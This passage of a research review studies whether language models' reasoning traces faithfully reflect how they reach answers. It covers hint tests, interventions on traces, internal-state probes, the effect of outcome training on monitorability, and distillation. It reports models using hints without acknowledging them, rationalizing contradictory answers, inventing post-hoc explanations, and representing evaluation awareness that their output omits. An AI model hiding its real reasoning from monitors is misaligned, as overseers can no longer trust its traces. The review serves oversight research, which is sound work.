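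The exact percentages are much less certain because they depend on who or what reads the traces. Young (2026) classified 10,276 traces from 12 open models in three ways. In every case, a hint had influenced the answer. A keyword search found that 74.4% of the traces acknowledged the hint, keywords combined with a language model gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 acting as a judge gave 69.7%. *Lie to Me* reports an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for R1, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues found, but the two studies used different questions, hints and judges. Both found that models sometimes use a hint without mentioning it, though no single percentage describes how often a given model does so.

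*Lie to Me* also compares the trace with the answer. Keyword matching found acknowledgments of hints in 93.0% of traces and none of the answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For R1, it found them in 95.5% of traces and 72.5% of answers. Keyword matching is crude, but not crude enough to explain a gap of 93 points. Someone who reads only the answer can miss a hint that the trace mentions.

### An omitted hint is not a false step

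A trace is a short text, so it can't describe all of the computation spread across the network. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count this incompleteness as unfaithfulness. Suppose a hint, such as a professor's remark, makes a model consider option C more seriously, and the model then finds a real argument for C. The trace may describe that argument accurately and still omit the hint. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models may leave hints out because statements in a trace usually help the model do something, and mentioning the hint may not help.

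Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their hint test classified at least 80% of the relevant traces as unfaithful. They then replaced each of these traces with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in up to 60%, so the traces in those cases had contributed something to the answer. In another test, they trained the model to unlearn individual steps and checked whether its answer changed when it answered without a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

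They also used causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the trace. Part of the effect passed through traces that never mentioned the hint, which means the hint changed the reasoning and the reasoning then influenced the answer. This is good evidence that a trace can omit a cause of the answer without being an explanation made up afterward.

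Their sampling experiment is less reassuring. They adapted pass@k to estimate the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. With the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b reached almost 0.9 at 16 traces, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. They take gemma's result as a sign that its individual traces were merely incomplete, but a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would do as well if the rate were the same for every question (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). When the hint was in metadata or in a pattern of black squares marking the answers, drawing more traces barely raised the estimate.

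As with the copied pencil answer, an omission may not harm a student model that trains on a sound argument for C, but it matters to someone checking for a leaked answer key, who usually has only one trace to read.

### Asking the question both ways round

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions about facts such as the release dates of films and the locations of places. Each pair consists of a comparison and its reverse, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", so one answer must be yes and the other no.

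For example, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it reasoned about hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered yes. But in one trace it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. Each trace looks reasonable alone, but no consistent rule could produce both. Over 200 attempts at each question, the model answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

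Random mistakes can also cause contradictions, so Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and required accuracy on the two questions to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across all questions of the same type, and the question it answered less accurately had to be the one where that tendency gave the wrong answer.

| Model | Question pairs that met the conditions |
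|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

The rate in the last row amounts to two pairs and was measured with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. With 64,000 tokens, it rose slightly because the model sometimes invented reasons for answering yes or no to questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

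These patterns look like rationalization, in which the model leans towards an answer first and then writes reasons for it. The wording might instead affect which facts the model recalls, in which case a trace could faithfully record reasoning from a wrong date. As evidence for rationalization, Arcuschin and colleagues report that models sometimes kept the same facts across responses to one question but changed them for the reversed question. They also found that the network's internal activity already contained part of the bias before the reasoning began. They still describe the direction of causality as unsettled.

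The low rates suggest that reasoning models seldom fail in this particular way, but they don't show that 99.96% of Claude's traces were faithful. A model that copies the right answer every time without saying so never contradicts itself. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that consistent answers are necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also found illogical shortcuts to right answers on hard mathematics problems. The model didn't acknowledge the shortcuts in the trace, but classified those steps as illogical when asked about them separately.

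### Cutting and altering the trace

Unlike hint and contradiction tests, intervention tests change the trace to measure how much it affects the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham and colleagues, introduced a simple version that cuts the trace off after each sentence, has the model answer from what remains, and compares that answer with the original. If the answer stops changing halfway through the trace, the second half is probably post hoc, meaning the model wrote it after its answer was fixed.

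Post hoc reasoning can still be faithful. A model might compute 3 × 4 + 5 in a single run of the network and then write out the same two steps. The trace would describe its method correctly, even though the model didn't need to write the steps to get the answer. So a trace with little causal effect on the answer isn't necessarily unfaithful.

How much a trace affects the answer also depends on what the model can do without it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its traces more than smaller and larger models from the same family did. The larger models may have depended less on their traces partly because they could answer more of the questions immediately.

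An unchanged answer is also ambiguous because the model may have used the altered step and corrected it. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the original step has a girl with 5 apples buy 3 more, for a total of 8. The experimenter changes this to 7 more and a total of 12. The model can continue as if the total were still 8, notice the error and return to 8, or carry 12 forward. The first response suggests that the model bypassed the step, while in the second it used the text. Both give 8, so a test that records only final answers can't tell them apart.

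Current reasoning models often seem to correct errors in their traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the traces of nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and let each model continue its own trace. The changes included inserting random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, an invented mathematical fact or a wrong step. In most settings the models nearly always recovered, although changes near the start did more damage. Recovery often came with expressions of doubt such as "wait", and irrelevant or misleading text could more than triple the length of the trace, so the models were processing the altered text even when their answers stayed the same. The test used only problems that all nine models had already solved, which probably made recovery easier.

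Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model reworded the partial trace without changing its content, the continuation was shorter, contained fewer expressions of doubt, and was less accurate. A reader who extracts only the argument from a trace therefore misses part of how the text affects the model.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of each step without editing the text. It stops a trace after each step, samples 50 continuations, and records the share that reach the original final answer. A step is consequential if it changes that share by more than 10 percentage points. For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, only 1.8% of steps in mathematics problems were consequential, and the text gave little indication of which ones. In one geometry trace, two steps raised the possibility of an earlier mistake in similar words. The first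 did not change the share of continuations that reached the final answer, while the second, in which the model found a sign error, raised it from 52% to 94%.

A step that isn't consequential can still be necessary. If a model almost always computes a required sum correctly, writing the sum down doesn't change its expected answer, but the model might fail if it skipped that step. The low figure therefore means that few steps change the expected answer, not that the model could skip the other 98%.

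### Placing a reason in the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, used 50 requests for lists in which the model almost always included a particular item, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They started the model's trace with an instruction to avoid that item and a reason for doing so, which was either hostile (Einstein is human, and the model hates humans) or mild (pseudoscientific groups have misused his name). They then asked the model why it had left the item out.

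| Model | Hostile reason: item still listed | Hostile reason: model disclosed it | Mild reason: item still listed | Mild reason: model disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted text, every model listed the item more than 99% of the time. The trace therefore affected the answers in this experiment, though a blunt instruction such as "NO Einstein" is much more forceful than most of what a model writes for itself. Afterwards, the models often invented acceptable explanations for their answers, such as a wish to cover different fields of science.

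Hao and colleagues conclude that a model's explanations can hide the reasoning it followed. That seems right, but since the trace contained the real reason, the result counts against questioning the model afterwards, not against reading its trace. The disclosure rates may also be somewhat too low, because the paper describes asking the follow-up question after all 30,000 altered responses. Those would include responses that had kept the item and so had no omission to explain. This would affect R1 most.

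### Reading the answer inside the network

Researchers can also look for the answer in the network's internal activity while the model is still writing. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output stage to an intermediate layer to get a rough estimate of the token the model will output. At each step, they recorded whether this estimate gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether the text had stated that answer yet. They counted a step as aligned if both were true or neither was.

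With invented readings, the pencil problem from the start of the report might look like this:

| Step | Internal probability of 17 | Above 0.3? | Text has stated 17? | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena has 3 boxes of 4 pencils. | 0.10 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 × 4 = 12. | 0.70 | Yes | No | No |
| She buys 5 more. | 0.85 | Yes | No | No |
| 12 + 5 = 17. | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Alignment in this example is 50%. The average across nine open models and seven benchmarks was 61.9%. Alignment measures only timing, so it isn't the share of steps that are faithful. In the example, the network arrives at a sum before writing it, but every step may still describe its method correctly.

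Li and colleagues then sorted the mismatches. In the largest category, which made up 58.0%, the internal reading barely changed during the step. They interpret this as the model continuing to write after it had settled on an answer. Their most direct evidence is that replacing such steps with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas replacing nearby or random steps hurt accuracy more. In a separate check, removing the part of the network's activity that pointed to the answer changed whether the output was right in up to 55% of cases. This supports the internal reading itself, though the figure was the largest effect among several settings and came from a small sample.

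The 58.0% is still hard to interpret because the category's definition seems to also include steps where the reading stays steadily low after the text has stated the answer. Li and colleagues report that in 85% of the steps in this category, the reading had not locked onto the answer at least two steps before the text did. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, alignment was about 0.90 for the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters but 0.19 for the 14-billion-parameter model. It is hard to see why the middle model would reason so differently, so part of the difference may come from how the models format their answers. These doubts affect the finding that traces often contain text with little effect on the answer less than they affect either percentage.

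The Jacobian lens, a newer tool, estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce later. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used it to follow how internal states change across layers and over the course of a trace, then trained a simple classifier on traces already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. With Qwen3, the classifier averaged 74.9% balanced accuracy on five datasets, compared with 57.5% for a language model that read only the text and 50% for guessing. The internal states clearly contain information that the reader of a trace lacks. But the classifier still got about one trace in four wrong, and it can be no better than the labels it learned from.

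In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version of the lens in *Circuits Updates*. It fits separate estimates to different groups of internal states and discards the noisy ones, and it more reliably picked out intermediate values that a model used in its reasoning. They present this as an early result, but if it holds up, researchers could check whether a trace contains the right intermediate steps, as well as when the answer settled.

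Another approach translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. The first describes an internal state in words, and the second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the descriptions also need to be tested for faithfulness. The team confirmed its case studies with other methods.

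Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that read a model's internals, though these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, internal readings are most useful as a second source of evidence that can contradict a trace.

### When the model needs its trace

Many hint tests have the weakness that a model can copy an answer without reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions weren't hard enough to require a trace, and that a model might be unable to hide its real reasoning on harder tasks. According to a summary by Du and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues and METR's Sydney Von Arx both observed in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

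The argument is that a single run of the network can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence, so the model has to use the text to carry out a long calculation. A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without writing anything about it. But if using the hint requires a long calculation, the intermediate results have to appear somewhere in the trace, where a reader might notice them.

Du and colleagues showed that a hint can remove the need for a trace. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral questions about real-life situations. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that suggested a verdict, only 15% did, because the answer was nearly certain from the start. Hint tests therefore tend to examine traces under conditions where they matter least. Chen and colleagues found fewer mentions of hints on harder questions, but this doesn't contradict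 the argument, because a question that is very hard to solve can still be trivial to answer from a hint.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* provides more direct evidence from 11 models. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate, but the rate stayed near the baseline when using the hint required computation. The argument predicts this, though a model may also follow few complex hints because it fails to work them out. The result suggests that complex influences are hard to hide, but it doesn't establish that every trace on a hard problem is complete.

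Li and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, alignment was lower where traces improved accuracy most (correlation −0.42). This result depends heavily on ProsQA, a planning benchmark, and a second measure of correlation was not statistically significant. Even if the result holds, a trace can contain a few steps that the model needs and much more text that it doesn't. Li and colleagues measured when the answer appeared, so their result is little evidence of whether the necessary steps were true. It does mean that a reader can't assume every sentence in a useful trace helped the model reach its answer.

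A more basic limit is that text can be necessary for the answer without being readable, as with the small models trained on scrambled sentences. *State over Tokens* proposes that a trace is working memory. If so, a number that a later step uses is evidence about the computation, but the explanation around it may not be.

Someone checking a model can learn more from a reason that appears in its trace than from the absence of one. A stated plan to use a leaked answer key deserves investigation. A trace without such a plan is weak evidence that the model didn't cheat if the model could have used the key without writing about it, and somewhat stronger evidence if cheating would have taken a long calculation.

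The size of the second group depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into the trace. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces are less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model may therefore not need to write out its reasoning for a problem that an older model could solve only by doing so.

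## Does training make traces more faithful?

Outcome training makes a model more accurate, and on some tasks it also makes the model rely more on the reasoning it writes, most dependably where accuracy rises a great deal. On many other tasks, the model learns to answer without using its trace, which shrinks to a vague plan or a stock phrase. Some fine-tuning on good traces beforehand, or an extra reward for traces the model uses, prevents much of this decline, but neither guarantees that a trace is faithful.

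### Rewarding whatever came before the answer

An outcome reward credits every token of a successful attempt equally, so training reinforces any text that comes before a right answer. Such training improves traces only if some traces lead to right answers more often than others.

Suppose they don't, because the network works out the answer from the question alone. The chance of a right answer is then the same number *g* after every trace *r*, and the expected push on the trace is

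$$\sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x)\, g\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x) = g\, \nabla_\theta \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x) = g\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible traces add up to one, so the training updates to those probabilities cancel on average. In any single batch, though, some traces precede right answers by chance, so the trace can drift. The reward can keep rising as this happens, because training also changes how the network gets from the question to the answer.

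### Two measures of a trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, followed two properties of traces through training. To measure causal importance, they cut a trace of *T* tokens after each token *k* and made the model answer immediately. If *p*ₖ is the probability that the model then gives to its original final answer, causal importance is

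$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, measures how far apart two distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. With *m* as the average of the two distributions,

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m)$$

If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 at every step, every term is zero and so is the score. If the probability stays at 0.2 until the last step and then jumps to 0.9, *m* is 0.55 and the two KL divergences are 0.258 and 0.293. Nearly every term equals their average, so the score is about 0.28 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The highest possible score is about 0.69.

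The score also depends on what follows the decisive step. If the jump from 0.2 to 0.9 comes halfway through the trace, the score is about 0.14. A model that spends the second half of its trace checking its answer therefore scores half as much as one that stops when it finds it, although checking doesn't make a trace less faithful.

The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether a trace leads to the same answer without the question. A program deletes the final answer from the trace, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, uses the rest to reach an answer, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. For the pencil problem, "3 × 4 = 12. 12 + 5 =" leads to 17 either way, while "Multiply the boxes by the pencils in each, then add the new ones" leads to 17 only with the question.

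Sufficiency is a lenient test, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because a trace can pass with steps missing. It also doesn't test validity. The trace that subtracts boxes from pencils would pass, since anyone who follows it gets 17. Using GPT-4.1-mini as the second model instead gave nearly the same scores.

### Forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles that range from geometry to matrix manipulation and small sudokus. They chose tasks that the model solved only some of the time. For each task, they used 20,000 examples and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The model could already follow instructions but had no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning.

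Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was more or less fixed before it wrote anything. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

The traces changed in different ways. On geometry problems, they began to include slopes, line equations and the point where two lines meet. On matrix problems, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to outlines of the required operations, with no intermediate matrices. On small sudokus, the trained model wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules but showed none of the deductions in the text. After the same training, Llama-3.2-3B wrote "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, on one kind of number puzzle.

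Another experiment supports the explanation that the model didn't need these traces. Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model on the same tasks to answer immediately, without a trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 points more accurate on average than the copies that reasoned first. On the remaining tasks, the copies that reasoned first were 18 points more accurate. So most of the low-scoring traces were probably useless rather than deceptive. A vague plan might even describe correctly what the network does, but it contains almost nothing that a checker can verify.

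The model tended to write informative traces after training if it had already written informative traces on the same task before training. The correlation between values before and after training was 0.62 for sufficiency and 0.40 for causal importance.

These models are small, the tasks are short, and the decline didn't occur in every case. The 1.5-billion-parameter version ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks, while sufficiency generally improved for the 7-billion-parameter version. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, outcome training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

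Even there, a more informative trace wasn't necessarily valid. One problem is to find the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), so its area is 4.5. In the sample trace that Yu and colleagues print, the trained model instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5.

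### Does outcome training reveal hints?

Hint tests give a similarly mixed picture. Chen and colleagues had found that Claude mentioned hints more often early in outcome training, after which the rate levelled off. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, looked for the same pattern in two open models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. A second model read each trace and judged whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that it caught by the share of uninfluenced answers that it cleared, so a reader that gets 80% of each right scores 0.64. Averaged over the two models, the score changed as follows:

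| Training problems | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and its size depended heavily on the training problems. In a separate comparison on mathematics with the smaller model, the average score was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. The model rarely earns a reward on hard problems, so it gets little feedback to learn from.

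Xiong and colleagues also looked for the cause. Higher scores went with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, while the answer's attention to the trace tended to decrease. (Attention here means the weights a transformer uses to combine information from earlier tokens.) This suggests that signs of a hint became easier to find in the traces without the model relying on the traces more. Attention weights are only indirect evidence, however. A more direct test changed the end of a trace to see whether the answer changed accordingly, and the 4-billion-parameter model's results on this test mostly rose and fell with its hint score.

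Outcome training can also make hint use less visible in traces. In an experiment from *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only in tests. In tests throughout training, the model followed these hints, but its traces acknowledged them less and less often. The studies differ too much in their models, problems and judges to support a general rule that outcome training makes traces either more or less faithful.

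### Teaching the trace first

Since good traces at the start tended to remain good, Yu and colleagues tried improving the start. They picked eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, explain solutions as if to a student. Then they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the explanations, leaving out the final answers, and continued with ordinary outcome training. The approximate scores at the end were:

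| Explanations used | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from a plateau of about 30% without the explanations to roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on full traces helped Llama learn from weak rewards.

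Two to eight examples had a lasting effect, which is remarkable. But the explanations also describe a method for solving the puzzles that the model may not have known. Causal importance could have increased because this method needs written steps, rather than because the model learned a general habit of writing down what it relies on. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on the same tasks they tested, so the results don't show whether the effect carries over to other tasks.

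### Rewarding the trace directly

The other remedy needs no example traces. Yu and colleagues added one of the two measures to the outcome reward:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha \cdot \text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta \cdot \text{CIR}$$

SR stands for sufficiency, and the weights α and β worked best at 1. Measuring causal importance after every token would take too much computation during training, so each trace was cut at only ten points. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, while final accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three more training runs with the causal-importance reward confirmed this, although accuracy rose more slowly at first. The added rewards contain no information about how to solve a task, and they didn't reliably help on tasks that the model could hardly do to begin with.

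A model could earn the sufficiency reward just by copying the question into its trace. Yu and colleagues tested for this with a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question. Sufficiency still rose, so copying doesn't account for the whole gain.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* changes the parameter update rather than the reward. In its most successful method, only tokens in the trace contribute directly to the update, which discourages the model from learning a shortcut from prompt to answer. In the mathematics experiment with wrong hints, this method performed as well as ordinary training on problems without hints. The model still followed the wrong hints about as often as with ordinary training, but its traces continued to reflect them in about 90% of those cases.

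In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a trace for carrying information about the model's own output. The reward is the log of the ratio between an output's probability after its own trace and its average probability after all the traces the model wrote for that problem. Suppose there are four traces, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the answer is equally probable after all four traces, the reward is zero. A separate penalty for changing how the model responds to a given trace discourages it from inventing a private code.

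They tried this on a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to write shorter traces, which were less informative as a result. On graduate-level science questions, the training recovered 56% of the lost informativeness, as scored by an AI judge, and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. Removing copied answers from the traces hardly affected the results.

### High scores without faithfulness

A model could do well on both of Yu and colleagues' measures without being faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* argues that a faithful trace must determine the answer, be used by the model, and capture everything in the prompt that matters to the answer. A trace can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a model might need a written calculation to narrow four options to two, and then choose between them using a hint that the trace doesn't mention.

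Training on causal importance adds another risk, because a model can raise its score by getting worse at answering early instead of by writing better intermediate steps. The score rises when a complete trace makes the answer much more likely than a shortened one does. Sufficiency also rose in Yu and colleagues' models, which suggests that they didn't only get worse at answering early, and an AI judge found concrete steps and calculations in more of their traces.

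But the new steps weren't always the source of the answer. One model trained with an added reward had to count the ones in the binary form of 102,202,527. It wrote a string of 25 digits that contains 8 ones, then reported 16. The correct binary form has 27 digits, 17 of which are ones, so the model's answer was much closer to the truth than the count from its own string.

Different measures of faithfulness can also give conflicting results. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. But the distilled model scored higher on a measure of how much the answer changes without the trace, which is closely related to causal importance. In one training condition in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via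 Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, a measure based on cutting traces short improved slightly after training, but the model credited hints less often. A developer who trains on one measure therefore needs to test with another, preferably one that the training never rewarded.

On three sets of harmful requests, Anwar and colleagues' training didn't make the model's responses depend more on its traces. But it did make the traces more useful as a warning, because they better predicted whether a response would be safe. On HarmBench, one of the three sets, a second model's balanced accuracy in making this prediction rose from 63.8% to 74.6%.

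### Pressures in the other direction

Other parts of model development can undo such gains. Xiong and colleagues note from earlier studies that penalizing the content of traces can make them less informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data, and concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. The UK AI Security Institute has reached a similar view from its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

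## What makes one model's traces good training data for another?

A model can learn to reason from another model's traces even when many of them are wrong. It sometimes learns more from them than from correct solutions written by people. In the most useful traces, most steps are correct, enough of the work is shown, and the wording is already fairly probable under the student model. A trace can have all these properties without recording how the teacher model reached its answer.

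### Distillation from strong to weak

In distillation, a strong teacher model attempts each problem *x* several times, a program turns the attempts into training texts, and a weaker student model is trained to imitate them. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) represents the second step as an operator Φ, and the methods below differ mainly in this operator. The simplest Φ keeps only traces with right answers, while others also select, shorten or rewrite traces. Training then minimizes the usual fine-tuning loss, which is the sum of −log *p*_θ over the tokens of each text, averaged over the dataset, where *p*_θ is the probability the student assigns to each token given the preceding ones. This requires the teacher's text but not its parameters or token probabilities.

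Current practice goes back to January 2025, when DeepSeek used R1 to write about 800,000 solutions. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), the company filtered them for correctness and readability, then fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, without reinforcement learning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) credit two other datasets, s1 and LIMO, with showing that as few as a thousand well-designed examples can pass on complex reasoning patterns.

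In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used 17,000 R1 traces to raise Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's 2024 AIME score from 16.7% to 56.7%. Updating fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well as updating all of them. Because so little data and so few updated parameters were enough, the model probably learned a way of working through problems more than new mathematics.

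### Wrong answers against human solutions

Developers usually discard traces that end in a wrong answer. Chandra and colleagues tested whether those traces are useful for training. Their main teacher model, Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT, attempted each training problem 64 times. For each problem, they randomly picked one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, where possible, and trained separate student models on the right-answer and wrong-answer traces. They trained other students on the human-written solutions that came with the problems.

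The tasks included MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K, MBPP (short Python programs) and Countdown, a number puzzle with no human-written solutions. The table shows selected results. Each is the best test accuracy a student reached during training.

| Student and task | Human-written | Model-written, wrong answers | Model-written, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
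| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | – | 21% | 38% |

Picking the best test score inflates every entry, but the result in the first row also holds for average scores. Over five training runs, Gemma-2-2B averaged 16.2%, 18.3% and 22.3%, with standard deviations below one point. The Llama result on MATH is weaker because its average score, unlike its best, was lower with wrong-answer traces (15%) than with human ones (17%). Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 53% of the MATH problems before training, and no dataset helped it much.

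Traces with wrong answers can be useful training data because many of them are nearly right. In one problem, a pupil must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. There are 9 ways to do this. One trace reached 9 by coincidence, counting the three combinations with both mathematics courses three times (3 + 3 + 3). Another trace divided the problem into the correct three cases but got 15 because it used 6 instead of 3 for the number of ways to choose two courses from three. A model trained on the second trace would learn a better method.

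Chandra and colleagues read ten traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT that reached the right answer and ten that reached a wrong one. Four of the right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed, and six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems. The sample is tiny, but the results fit the other evidence that a right answer is a poor indicator of valid reasoning.

Developers can also use wrong-answer traces as examples of what to avoid. *Harnessing Negative Signals* describes a method that fine-tunes a student on right-answer traces, then trains it on both kinds with a loss that treats the wrong ones as negative examples. A student with 1.5 billion parameters reached 83.1% on MATH-500 with 131,000 traces, matching DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which had trained on 800,000. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong traces, because the two datasets differ in other ways.

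### When correctness still matters

On Countdown, right-answer traces worked about twice as well as wrong-answer traces. The task is to reach a target by using each given number once, for example 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. A right-answer trace contains the solution (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. A wrong-answer trace includes the step 63 − 6, although there is no 6 to use, and ends with an expression that equals 31. A nearly correct method helps little here because the task is to find one exact sequence of operations.

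Chandra and colleagues also asked the teacher for solutions in which every step was wrong. One problem says that 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade and asks how many lemons make 4 gallons. The answer is 3, but the flawed trace multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by a cube root, and gets 9.26. They mixed such traces with right-answer ones and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures:

| Training traces | Loss at the start of training | Accuracy on MATH |
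|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.86 | 17% |
| Right answers, none deliberately flawed | 0.57 | 23% |
| 25% flawed | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
| 75% flawed | 0.58 | 12% |
| 100% flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

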